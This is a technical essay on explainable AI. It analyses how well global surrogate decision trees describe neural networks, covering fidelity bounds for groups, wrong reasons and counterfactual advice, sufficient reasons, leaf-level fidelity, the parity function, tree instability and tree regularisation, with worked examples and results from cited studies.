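Fidelity measures only how often the tree and the network give the same answer. A tree can give every applicant the wrong reason for the network's decision, or the wrong advice about what to change, and still have 100% fidelity on the bank's records. Much of the dispute over global surrogates is about how common these errors are and whether high fidelity makes them unlikely.

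### A band that the tree misses

Suppose a network takes two features, x1 and x2, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. It outputs "yes" when x1 exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise, except that the answers swap when x2 exceeds 0.9. The surrogate is a tree with the single test "x1 > 0.5".

| Input (x1, x2) | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.30) | yes | yes |
| (0.9, 0.89) | yes | yes |
| (0.9, 0.91) | no | yes |
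| (0.2, 0.95) | yes | no |

The tree agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, but on none of those in the band where x2 exceeds 0.9. A greedy algorithm limited to one split would choose this tree, because the test on x1 lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.18 and a test on x2 doesn't lower it at all. Two more splits, one on each side, would make the tree match the network exactly. But a network with fifty features may have many more such bands than a readable tree can include.

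At (0.9, 0.89), both models output "yes". The tree implies that the only way to get a "no" is to lower x1 by 0.4, but raising x2 by slightly more than 0.01 is enough to change the network's output. For 28% of the inputs on which the two models agree, the smallest change that flips the network's output is a change in x2, which the tree never tests.

At (0.9, 0.89), the tree's reason for its answer is that x1 exceeds 0.5. If x1 stays at 0.9 and x2 varies over its whole range, the network's answer stays the same 90% of the time, so the reason is acceptable if one tolerates exceptions 10% of the time. Anyone who tolerates no exceptions must reject it at every point in the square, because the network's answer always depends on both features.

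The hospital tree that tests for retirement instead of age is a clearer case of a wrong reason, because the network does not use retirement at all. Someone could even choose this tree to hide the network's use of age.

### What an average guarantees for a group

Let F be the overall fidelity, p the share of inputs that belong to some group, and F_g the fidelity within that group. Fidelity outside the group can't exceed 1, so

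$$F \le p\,F_g + (1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad F_g \ge 1 - \frac{1-F}{p}.$$

The bound is lowest when all the disagreements fall inside the group, as they do in the band. Some values of the guaranteed fidelity are:

| Overall fidelity | Group of 50% | Group of 20% | Group of 5% | Group of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 80% | 0% |

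A surrogate with 95% fidelity can therefore disagree with the network on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population. A single applicant is such a small share p of the population that the bound guarantees nothing unless the fidelity is perfect.

### How uneven fidelity is in practice

Real disagreements may be spread more evenly than the bound allows. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets. They used half of each dataset to train the model to be explained, either a logistic regression or a network with one hidden layer. They used 30% to train the surrogates, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. No model received the person's sex or race as a feature.

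They fitted two kinds of global surrogate. One was a shallow decision tree. The other was a generalised additive model, which computes a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. The table gives the gap between overall fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group, in percentage points, for surrogates of the network:

| Prediction | People | Groups | Gap, tree | Gap, additive model |
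|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 (race) | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 (race) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The 13.5-point gap is large, but it comes from one dataset. On the other three, no gap exceeded 1.5 points, even when the model being explained was a logistic regression. In a variant of the experiment, the tree's overall fidelity on the law students was 90.5%. If it was similar in the main test, the tree agreed with the network on only about 79% of students in the group where its fidelity was lowest.

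Several unusual features of the law-school data could explain the result. It has five groups instead of two, which gives more chances for one to do badly, and the test set has only about 2,000 students. About 95% of the students passed the exam, and the network's own accuracy for its worst group was nearly 18 points below its average. A shallow tree can easily imitate the network on a group where it predicts a pass for almost everyone, but has too few tests to do so on a group with more mixed predictions.

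When Balagopalan and colleagues adjusted the network to make its predictions more equal across races, the tree's average gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. (Pushing further towards equality produced a network that predicted a pass for over 99% of students, which any surrogate could match.) When they instead trained the network on equal numbers of students from each race, the tree's gap for the worst-served group grew to 17.4 points. Balancing the tree's own training set did not reliably help on any of the four problems. The worst-served group isn't always the smallest; in the reoffending data, it was the larger of the two.

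Local explanations were not reliably better. LIME's gap for the network was 21.4 points on the law student data and 6.9 on the income data, both larger than the tree's. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP had no gap when it used all the features, but Shapley values add up to the model's output by construction, so this doesn't show that the individual values are right.

Uneven fidelity also distorts fairness audits. An auditor may want to know how much the rate of favourable predictions differs between two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates this gap by exactly the difference between its average errors in the two groups, counting errors as positive when its output is too high and negative when it is too low. On the law students, the tree's average errors differed by 4.9 points between races. The network's predicted pass rates differed by about 14 points, so an auditor who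 looked only at the tree could misjudge the gap by roughly a third.

In one simulation, a law-school admissions officer sees the network's prediction with an explanation. With a fidelity gap of up to 15 points, the officer would make over 200 additional mistakes among 60,000 applicants a year, or about a third of one per cent. The evidence for this figure is thin. The simulation uses four probabilities that the officer decides correctly, of which two come from a study in which people judged beer reviews and two are guesses about the effect of a poor explanation.

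### Asking what would change the answer

The bank's applicant may care less about the reason for the refusal than about what to do next. Whether a change would help depends on the network's output for a second input, the applicant after the change. If the tree agrees with the network on both the original and the altered input, it is right about the effect of the change. Fidelity can therefore cover changes, but only if someone measures it on altered inputs.

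High fidelity on real records usually doesn't show that a tree captures how the network's prediction would change if an input changed. For example, asking whether a retired 70-year-old's risk would fall if she went back to work requires a prediction for a working 70-year-old, and the hospital's records contain very few such patients. The tree that splits on retirement is wrong about nearly all of them, but they are so rare that this barely lowers its fidelity.

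Models can also disagree about the effect of a change when they rely on the same features. *ReasonX* describes two trees trained on separate halves of an income dataset. Both use age, education and capital gains to classify a 61-year-old man as earning at most $50,000. One tree's answer changes if his capital gains exceed $5,095.50, and the other's if they exceed $5,119, so a gain of $5,100 would change only the first tree's answer. A surrogate can differ from a network in the same way. The smallest change that flips a surrogate's prediction lands right at the edge of one of its leaves, where a slightly misplaced threshold matters most.

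When the output is a number, people often want to know how fast it rises with a feature, which is the slope. Two functions with close outputs can have very different slopes. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the surrogate outputs x, and the network outputs

$$h(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x).$$

The two never differ by more than 0.01, and the surrogate's R² is above 0.999. The surrogate's slope is 1 everywhere. The network's slope is

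$$h'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x),$$

which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for about 47% of inputs. For nearly half of all cases, then, a tiny rise in x lowers the network's output, while the surrogate predicts the opposite.

If two functions are within 0.01 of each other at every input, the effect of any change in the input differs by at most 0.02 between them. This makes the surrogate in the example reliable for a rise of 0.5 in x, though it is still useless for a rise of 0.001. The bound holds only if the outputs are close at every input, and a high R² only means that they are close on average.

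A tree with constant leaves has no useful slope, because its output is the same throughout each leaf and jumps at the edges. With 100 leaves of equal width, such a tree can match the function h(x) = x on [0, 1] to within 0.005, yet its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. If an applicant uses such a tree to check whether a slightly higher income would help, the answer will almost always be "no". The linear leaves of GLEAMS do have slopes, but these need not match the network's. The leaves of an exact tree, such as RENTT's, have the same slopes as the network for the inputs that the tree covers.

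### Tests that make no difference to the case

A path through a tree can be a poor reason even when the tree matches the network on every input. Suppose a network predicts high risk for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: smoker, over 50, and high cholesterol. A tree that tests one feature at a time computes this exactly:

```
if smoker:
    if over 50:  high
    else:
        if high cholesterol:  high
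        else:                 low
else:
    if over 50:
        if high cholesterol:  high
        else:                 low
    else:  low
```

A 40-year-old smoker with high cholesterol follows the path "smoker, not over 50, high cholesterol", which ends in "high". A smoker with high cholesterol is at high risk at any age, but a reader could easily think that being under 50 contributed to the prediction. If each condition holds independently for half of the patients, half of all patients get a path with an irrelevant test. Changing the order of the tests doesn't help, because the three conditions play the same role. A single m-of-n test, as in TREPAN, would avoid the problem.

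Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, use a stricter definition of a reason. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for a model's answer on an input x if the values of those features settle the answer, whatever the other features are:

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

The left side is the model's output when the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. S is a sufficient reason exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter that output. For the 40-year-old, "smoker" and "high cholesterol" together are a sufficient reason.

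In a tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of features is sufficient by finding all the leaves that an input with those values could reach and seeing whether they give the same answer. An explanation can therefore be shortened by starting with all the features and going through them in turn, dropping each one if the rest remain sufficient. The result contains no superfluous features, but it may not be the shortest sufficient set.

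For example, suppose a model predicts high risk for anyone over 65 and for any smoker with high cholesterol, and a patient meets all three conditions. The procedure ends with "smoker and high cholesterol" if it drops age first, and with "over 65" alone if it drops smoking first. The shortest reason may not be on the patient's path. A tree that tests smoking and cholesterol before age sends this patient to a leaf after two tests, without checking age.

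Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one input is NP-complete even for a decision tree, so no known algorithm is fast on every tree. Bassan and colleagues credit the NP-completeness result to Barceló and others (2020). The problem is harder for neural networks, because even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient can be intractable.

These results are about the worst case, and they matter little for a tree that a person can read. A tree with 15 tests uses at most 15 features, so there are at most 32,768 sets of features, and a computer can check them all in moments. Anyone who gives an applicant a path as the reason for a decision should run this check first. The check may not be feasible for a tree with hundreds of features.

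Bassan and colleagues' new result is that the corresponding global problem is easier. A set of features is globally sufficient if it is a sufficient reason for every input. They prove that the smallest such set is unique and that, for trees, comparing pairs of leaves finds it in polynomial time. But this set only lists the features that affect the output for some input. In the example with three conditions, it contains all three, so it doesn't help explain the prediction for the 40-year-old.

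One input can also have a huge number of equally good reasons. If a model predicts high risk for anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and a patient meets all 20, then any ten of them form a smallest sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 possible reasons. The reasons derived from a surrogate and a network could therefore be entirely different and both be correct. Many evaluations compare two lists of important features, but this is not a fair test of whether the surrogate's reason is right. A fairer test is to fix the features in the tree's reason, vary the others and check whether the network's output stays the same.

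### Reporting fidelity for each leaf

If a bank runs both models on an applicant and the answers differ, the tree can't explain the decision. Even when they agree, the bank can't tell much from the overall fidelity about whether the models also agree on similar applicants. *ReasonX* therefore gives each leaf of a surrogate its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's answer to an input that reaches it. The user can set a minimum fidelity and get no explanation from leaves below it.

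Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer a similar measure. For one input, it is the share of inputs in the same leaf to which the network gives the same answer as it gives to that input. In the band example, this is 0.9 for an input below the band and 0.1 for an input inside it. The average over all inputs is 0.82. They show that for a surrogate tree this average equals

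$$1 - \sum_{\text{leaves}} \text{share of inputs in the leaf} \times \text{Gini impurity of the network's answers there}.$$

Both the single values and the average depend on which inputs are used. In an example by Dasgupta and colleagues, an explanation of an animal classifier can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

Demanding high fidelity from each leaf means leaving some people without an explanation. *ReasonX* reports this cost for 100 test cases from the Adult income data, where the black box was probably an ensemble of boosted trees. The table gives the share of cases that received an explanation:

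| Tree | Overall fidelity | Minimum of 80% per leaf | Minimum of 90% | Minimum of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 92.1% | 81% | 76% | 70% |
| Five levels | 94.8% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

A tree with three levels and a minimum precision of 95% gives no explanation for nearly a third of people. Precision is the share of cases covered by a rule for which the black box gives the rule's answer. The rules for the remaining people had an average precision of 97.9%. Anchors, a local method that searches for a set of conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer, reached 93.0% with the same minimum. This comparison favours the tree, because Anchors returned a rule for every case, including the difficult ones that the tree left out.

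Leaf fidelity still doesn't show where in a leaf the tree and the network disagree. In the band example, both leaves have 90% fidelity, and nothing indicates that x2 matters. The bound for groups applies within a leaf as it does to the whole population. A leaf can also have perfect fidelity and give the wrong reason, as happens in the retirement tree for most of the hospital's patients.

With *ReasonX*, a user can ask which changes to an input would flip the answer, under conditions such as "age must not decrease". The tree supplies a region of altered inputs that satisfy those conditions. A leaf's fidelity is an average over the whole leaf, so it may not hold in a smaller region. *ReasonX* therefore draws 10,000 points evenly from the region, runs the black box on each and reports how often its answer matches the tree's prediction. If the region is a single point, one query is enough. The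 method works only if the continuous features have limits and the others stay fixed, and it ignores correlations between features.

This check protects an applicant from advice that wouldn't work, but it can't find a change that the tree missed. At (0.9, 0.89), the tree's advice is to lower x1 to 0.5, and a query confirms that the network then outputs "no". Neither the tree nor the query reveals the much smaller change in x2, because the tree has no test for it.

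On the Adult data, the changes proposed by a three-level surrogate averaged 0.065, measured as the sum of the changes in rescaled features. DiCE, which searches for altered cases using the model itself, proposed changes of 0.82 or more. The comparison reports only distances and running times, not how often the proposed changes flipped the black box's prediction, so it doesn't show that the surrogate's much smaller changes are better.

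### One large tree that nobody writes out

A surrogate has to be small only because someone has to read all of it. To explain one prediction, a person needs to read only one path, which can be short even if the tree is enormous. A tree with 30 levels can have about a billion leaves, but no path has more than 30 tests.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use this to draw local explanations from one large surrogate without ever building it. Their algorithm computes only the path for the case at hand:

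1. Start at the root.
2. Work out which feature the tree would test at this node, by querying the network.
3. Record the feature and follow the branch that fits the case.
4. Repeat until the path reaches a leaf.
5. Fix the recorded features, vary the others at random, and query the network to check that its answer rarely changes. If it changes too often, return no explanation.

The algorithm always chooses features by the same rule, so all the explanations come from the same tree. Roughly, it picks the feature that, once fixed, makes the network's answer least sensitive to random changes in the others. This rule can handle exclusive-or, where Gini impurity fails, because an answer that depends on two features in combination becomes more stable once either is fixed. Fixing an irrelevant feature doesn't make it more stable.

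The algorithm returns a set of features that Blanc and colleagues call a certificate, which is a sufficient reason that allows some exceptions. If the features in the set keep their values and the others vary, the network's answer changes with probability at most ε. They prove that the algorithm finds a certificate for all but a share δ of inputs. The certificate's size depends on ε, δ and the average number of features needed to determine the network's answer, not on the total number of features. The algorithm avoids the hardness of finding the smallest reason because it doesn't have to return the smallest one and may fail on some inputs.

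For such a guarantee, the proof requires the large tree to disagree with the network on at most εδ/2 of inputs. If a reason may have exceptions in 10% of the cases it covers, and one person in ten may go without a reason, this limit is 0.5%, so the tree needs 99.5% fidelity. The requirement is this strict because disagreements can be concentrated in some leaves. If a tree disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, as many as half of all inputs can be in leaves where the disagreement is 10%. Few readable trees come near 99.5% fidelity, which is a good reason to use a large tree that people don't have to read.

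The guarantee assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The features of real patients and applicants don't meet these conditions, and the credit-card tree of Marton and colleagues shows the risk of relying on artificial inputs. A certificate can also mislead about the effect of changing an input, as in the band example. At (0.9, 0.89), "x1 is 0.9" meets the definition with 10% exceptions, yet raising x2 by 0.02 flips the network's output.

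This method does not provide the overview that makes a global surrogate attractive, but the algorithm can recover part of it by computing the first few levels of the tree or the paths of several people at once. Two applicants whose paths separate only near the bottom are similar in a way that affects the network's predictions.

### Keeping to questions about the population

Another reply is that global surrogates were never meant for individual cases, and people should use them only for questions about the whole population. Fidelity helps answer some of these questions. If a surrogate agrees with the network on a share F of inputs, then any overall rate calculated from it, such as the share of applicants it approves, differs from the network's rate by at most 1 − F. With 95% fidelity, the network's approval rate is within five percentage points of the surrogate's.

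For a group with share p, the possible error grows to (1 − F)/p, where F is fidelity. At 95% fidelity, the approval rate for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants can be off by 50 percentage points. The law-school results show that such errors can be large in practice, though far below that limit. Using the tree to infer which inputs the network depends on is riskier still. The single-split tree correctly shows that x1 determines most of the network's answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that x2 never matters.

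I would accept this reply for overall rates and broad patterns.

A global explanation does not show an applicant why the bank refused the loan, so the bank would need a separate local explanation.

### Counting the hidden errors

An experiment could measure how often a surrogate that matches a network's prediction is wrong about the reason for it or about how changing an input would affect it. The experiment would start with networks trained on real tabular data, several surrogates of different sizes for each network, and real cases on which the surrogate and the network agree.

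An experimenter can easily count errors about changes by altering each case in ways that a person might ask about, such as 10% more income or a return to work, running both models on the altered case, and recording how often only one of them changes its answer. This requires only queries, so it works for a network of any size. The error rate depends heavily on which changes are tested. In the band example, raising x2 by 0.02 would expose an error in about 2% of the cases where the models agree, while replacing x2 with a random value would expose an error in 10%.

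The tree's reason for a prediction is the set of tests on the case's path, leaving out any that make no difference to the tree's answer. To check a reason against the network, the experimenter fixes the features used in those tests and redraws the others. The reason fails if the network's answer stays the same in less than a chosen share of the redraws, say 95%. With 15 yes-or-no features there are only 32,768 possible inputs, so a computer can check every reason exactly.

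The test should be run twice, once with values redrawn from the records of similar patients and once with each feature drawn independently. The retirement tree passes the first test and fails the second. A surrogate that passes only with real records probably relies on a feature that is only correlated with the one the network uses.

The results would show whether these errors become rare as fidelity rises from 90% to 99%. If they do, fidelity is a reasonable guide to single predictions. If the errors are still common at 99%, a bank or hospital would have to test reasons and changes separately. Repeating the test with a tree trained on the true labels would show how much of the agreement comes from the data alone.

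## How small and how stable a faithful surrogate can be

If a surrogate tree disagrees with the network on too many cases, growing it larger usually helps, because more tests bring it closer to the network. But at some size people can no longer read the tree. Fitting a tree of any size to the same network again may also produce a different tree.

### Giving up part of the input space

One way to keep a surrogate small is to have it describe only part of the input space. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe surrogates by their complexity, fidelity and coverage, the size of the region a surrogate is meant to describe. A global surrogate has full coverage, while LIME's linear models have very little. In one of their toy examples, a tree with five levels and seven leaves matched a black box on 92% of the plane. They argue that on a smaller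 region, a tree of the same size would match the black box at least as well, or a smaller tree would match it equally well.

One experiment used a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. It fitted a logistic regression to the network's answers on points drawn from a circle around one input, then repeated this with smaller and smaller circles. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank. The coefficient of the first feature also changed sign, from positive in the widest circle to negative in the narrower ones. Whether that feature appears to push the network towards "yes" therefore depends on the radius, and both answers can be correct for their own circle.

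Smaller regions are easier to describe on average, but a particular region can be much harder than the whole input space. If several regions together make up the input space, each could reuse the global tree, so their average fidelity can't be lower than the global one. For an example of a harder region, the network from the previous section answers "yes" when x1 exceeds 0.5 and swaps its answers when x2 exceeds 0.9. A tree with one test matches it on 90% of the unit square. In the small square with sides of 0.2 around the point (0.5, 0.9), the network computes exclusive-or, and no tree with one test gets above 50%. For an applicant at (0.51, 0.91), narrowing the region lowers the best one-test tree's fidelity until the region is so narrow that the network gives only one answer in it.

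### A function that no small tree can match

Some networks have no small tree even approximately. The parity function takes n yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With two features, it is exclusive-or. A network can compute it with n hidden units that all use the sum s of the features:

$$\mathrm{relu}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-n+1).$$

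The output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and keeps zigzagging between 0 and 1, which takes twenty units for twenty features.

Now suppose a tree tests one feature at a time. If the path to some leaf leaves out a feature, flipping that feature changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf is wrong for half of its inputs. An exact tree must therefore test every feature on every path, which takes 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for twenty features. Accepting some errors hardly helps. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that tests every feature holds only one input in 2ⁿ, and all other leaves are right half the time, so a tree with L leaves has a fidelity of at most

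$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

If a network computes whether an even or odd number of twenty binary features are on, a decision tree with 1,000 leaves can agree with it on at most 50.05% of the possible inputs. A decision set does no better, since with "even" as the default it needs 524,288 rules of twenty conditions each to match the network exactly.

The result depends on which tests the tree may use. TREPAN allows m-of-n tests such as "at least 7 of these 20 features are 1", and a chain of twenty such tests gives an exact tree with only 21 leaves. TREPAN would be unlikely to find this tree, because any test on nineteen or fewer of the features leaves odd and even equally common on both sides of the split, so a search that adds one condition at a time gains nothing until it has added all twenty.

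Parity is a worst case, and most networks trained on patient or loan data probably don't resemble it. TREPAN's heart-disease tree, for example, reached 94% fidelity with at most 15 tests. But parity shows that even a small network may have no short, faithful tree.

Language has a mild form of parity, because one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a second can reverse it back. Anyone who fits a tree to a language model also has to decide what the tree may test. Tests for single words need no preparation, but a short tree of them will miss most of the effects of word order. Tests for concepts chosen beforehand, such as "the customer is complaining", could make a short tree much more faithful. But a person or another model then has to label every text with those concepts, and the tree can't show that the language model relies on anything outside the list.

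### How much people can follow

Most algorithms measure readability by counting leaves, rules or conditions. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which of these counts matter to readers. They hand-wrote decision sets about imaginary aliens' food preferences, and matching ones about the aliens' medicines, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. People recruited online had to work out the recommendation for an alien, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

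The table gives the average number of seconds that each change to a decision set added to a correct answer:

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out in place | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

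A defined concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm". Giving it a name and its own line shortens the rules that use it. This slowed people down, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to help. The repetition effects were small enough to be due to chance, and the effects of lines and terms passed a strict correction for multiple tests in only one of the two settings.

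Going from two lines to ten thus added eight or nine seconds, and no change in the decision sets had a clear effect on accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a few rules to gain fidelity. However, the researchers removed people who failed the practice questions, which left only 52 to 70 of the original 150 in each experiment. Many of those removed were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard. The longest decision set also had only ten lines plus definitions, so we can't infer from the study how people would handle a tree with a hundred leaves.

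The comparison between concepts and lines isn't quite fair either, because readers had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Part of the six seconds is therefore time spent on an additional step of reasoning.

In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to work out a recommendation, and their answers were less accurate. A refused applicant is likely to ask such questions. Even if people can use a decision set to predict an answer, they may find it hard to work out what would change that answer.

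Earlier findings on size are mixed. Lage and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and another in which people had more trouble predicting a model's output from longer explanations. The form of the surrogate also matters. *Evaluating Argumentation Graphs as Global Explainable Surrogate Models for Dense Neural Networks* (Vilone and Longo, 2026) compares decision trees with graphs in which conflicting rules are linked by "attacks". Such a graph shows conflicts that a decision set resolves without displaying them, but the reader has to follow the attacks as well as the rules.

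### Why refitting gives a different tree

A tiny change in the sample of queries can alter the entire tree. Suppose that splitting loan applicants by income lowers the impurity of a network's answers by 0.100, and splitting them by debt lowers it by 0.099. On a finite sample, either split can appear better. The algorithm then looks for the best way to split each resulting group. Splitting by debt produces quite different groups from splitting by income, so the tests that follow may have nothing in common.

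Since queries are unlimited, one can keep drawing them until the winner is clear. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use a statistical test to decide when to stop. Suppose the best split leads a rival by Δ on n queries, and the standard error of this lead is σ/√n. A second set of n queries would give a lead with an error of its own, so the standard error of the difference between the two leads is σ√(2/n). The chance that the second set would favour the rival is below α if

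$$n > \frac{2\,z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where z_α is 1.28 for α = 10%. The algorithm adds up these chances over all the serious rivals and draws more queries if the total is too high.

Because the formula divides by Δ², nearly tied splits take many more queries to separate. With σ = 0.5, a lead of 0.01 takes about 8,200 queries and a lead of 0.001 takes about 820,000. No number of queries can settle an exact tie, so Zhou and colleagues set a cap and accept whichever split is ahead when they reach it.

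Their black boxes were random forests, but the test uses only a model's outputs, so it would also work for neural networks. In a simulation with five features, they kept one forest fixed and fitted a five-level tree to it 100 times. All 100 trees had the same structure when the cap was a million queries per split, but the structures varied with caps of 10,000 and 100,000. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs, and raising the cap barely changed this, so high fidelity does not show that a refitted tree would have the same structure.

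One study fitted trees to a forest that diagnoses depression from an 88-item questionnaire. The forest was trained on 836 patients, and the tree-fitting algorithm could generate up to 500,000 artificial patients for each split by slightly altering real ones. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It uses at most five questions per patient, and its predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time. These trees were far more stable than those of Bastani and colleagues, in which a third of the tests differed between runs, although the two studies used different data and measured stability differently.

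Fixing the random seed used to generate the queries also produces the same tree every time, but that tree is no less arbitrary, because another seed would have produced a different one. The test is better because it checks whether the network's behaviour determines the split.

Even so, the test accounts only for randomness in the queries. If the hospital retrained its forest on 836 other patients, the forest would change and the tree might change with it. Zhou and colleagues left this instability to later work. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn about depression from the tree, but it isn't a problem for someone who wants to describe one particular model, because a different model may need a different description.

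Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the stable trees were large enough. Statisticians can estimate how much a random forest's prediction would vary if the forest were trained on another sample. If the forest's predictions within a leaf differ by no more than this, splitting the leaf further would only fit noise. In both case studies, on depression and reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth before the predictions in the leaves became that uniform, so the readable trees left out real structure in the forests.

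### Several trees for one network

Sometimes the trees have different structures but make the same predictions. The network from the previous section that predicts high risk for at least two of "smoker", "over 50" and "high cholesterol" has twelve different exact trees with six leaves. Any of the three conditions can come first, and each branch can then test the other two in either order. If the conditions are equally common and independent, they are exactly tied as choices for each split, so more queries will never settle the order.

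All twelve trees have perfect fidelity, yet they can give the same patient different paths. A 40-year-old smoker with high cholesterol may get the path "smoker, high cholesterol" from one tree and "smoker, not over 50, high cholesterol" from another. The sufficient reason of Bassan and colleagues depends only on the function that the tree computes, so it is "smoker and high cholesterol" in all twelve. Removing irrelevant tests from a path therefore makes the explanation more stable as well as shorter.

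Two trees can also fit a network equally well but compute different functions. If each agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on up to 10%. They may also rely on different features, such as age in one tree and retirement status in the other.

Predictive models have the same ambiguity. Many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different features, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry consider this an opportunity, because one can choose the simplest or fairest of the accurate models. This makes sense for a model that will make the decisions, but not for a surrogate. A surrogate has to show whether the network actually responds to age or to retirement, and choosing the tree that looks fairer could hide that.

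A method can match a model's outputs while using different features than the model does. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve methods for turning a random forest into something readable, on 11 simulated problems and 67 public datasets. It measured how well each method agreed with the forest's predictions and, separately, how closely the method's variables matched those on which the forest's trees split. No method was best at everything. On a simulated exclusive-or problem, the rules that best reproduced the forest's predictions matched its variables poorly.

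Picking the most typical tree from the forest was generally the best way to match the forest's variables. On some problems, however, that tree's predictions were among the furthest from the forest's, and it could have as many as 671 splits. The most compact method needed only two to five splits in the simulations, but it usually matched the forest's numerical predictions less well than the best methods did.

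Mairhöfer and colleagues didn't measure stability. Their results also can't simply be applied to neural networks, because a network has no splits to count.

### Training the network to suit a small tree

If a network has no small faithful tree, one can train a different network that does. In 2018, Wu and others proposed adding a penalty to the training loss for the length of the explanation, a method called tree regularisation. They fit a tree to the network's current outputs and count how many tests an input passes on average before it reaches a leaf. Training then minimises

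$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average path length},$$

so a larger λ gives a network that a shorter tree can imitate.

Fitting a tree doesn't provide the gradient that gradient descent needs, so a second, small network estimates the tree's path length from the main network's weights. It learns from pairs of weights and measured path lengths collected during training. Because the estimator is a network, it has a gradient, which gradient descent can use to train the main network towards trees with shorter paths.

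*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) found that a single tree for all inputs is often too strict. Doctors, for example, don't expect the same rules to apply to surgical patients and everyone else. In the regional version, experts choose the regions beforehand, and each region gets its own tree. Penalising the total path length tended to reduce the trees for easy regions to a single answer while those for hard regions stayed complicated. Penalising only the region with the longest paths made training take about nine times as long, because two regions alternated as the one with the longest paths. The final method therefore penalises the few regions with the longest paths at once.

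The instability of trees was a problem here too. Many trees fit the same outputs equally well but have different path lengths, so the estimator's target kept changing. Wu and colleagues pruned subtrees that made no difference and fixed the random numbers used in fitting. Fixing them is reasonable here because the penalty only requires a consistent measure of length.

On a toy problem with five regions and 250 noisy training examples, the results were:

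| Training | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The penalty raised accuracy here because the unpenalised network had fitted the noise. The regional method was also the most accurate on four public datasets. Stronger penalties, however, reduce accuracy. The single-tree version easily collapsed into making the same prediction for every input. At the strongest penalties, the regional networks performed no better than ordinary trees trained separately on each region, so there was little reason to use a network.

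The trees agreed with the regional networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of examples across six datasets, with an average of 89%. This is modest for networks trained so that trees could approximate them, since one prediction in nine differs from the tree's. The reported fidelities are only for regularised networks, so they don't show how much the penalty improved agreement. Wu and colleagues don't want perfect agreement, because they hope the network will do better than the tree on difficult examples. If it does, the tree fails to explain the network's predictions on those examples, which are the ones a doctor would most want explained.

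*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that shows users a decision tree fitted to a network and lets them rewrite the tree's rules. CoExplain converts the edited tree into an equivalent network and can train that network further, with a penalty for moving too far from the user's tree. As in tree regularisation, a small model estimates this distance from the network's weights.

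In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the tree understood the model better than those who could only read it. One measure of understanding was how often people correctly predicted the model's answer. But an edited model partly follows rules that the user wrote, so it should be easier for that user to predict. The result supports editing as a way to build a model that people understand, but it is weak evidence of how well they understood the original network. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that fitted their own reasoning to more accurate ones that didn't, so a reader may prefer one surrogate to another for reasons other than accuracy.

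Tree regularisation, editing and the penalty of Schaaf and colleagues all change the network, so they can't explain decisions the original network has already made.

### A short tree for a particular question

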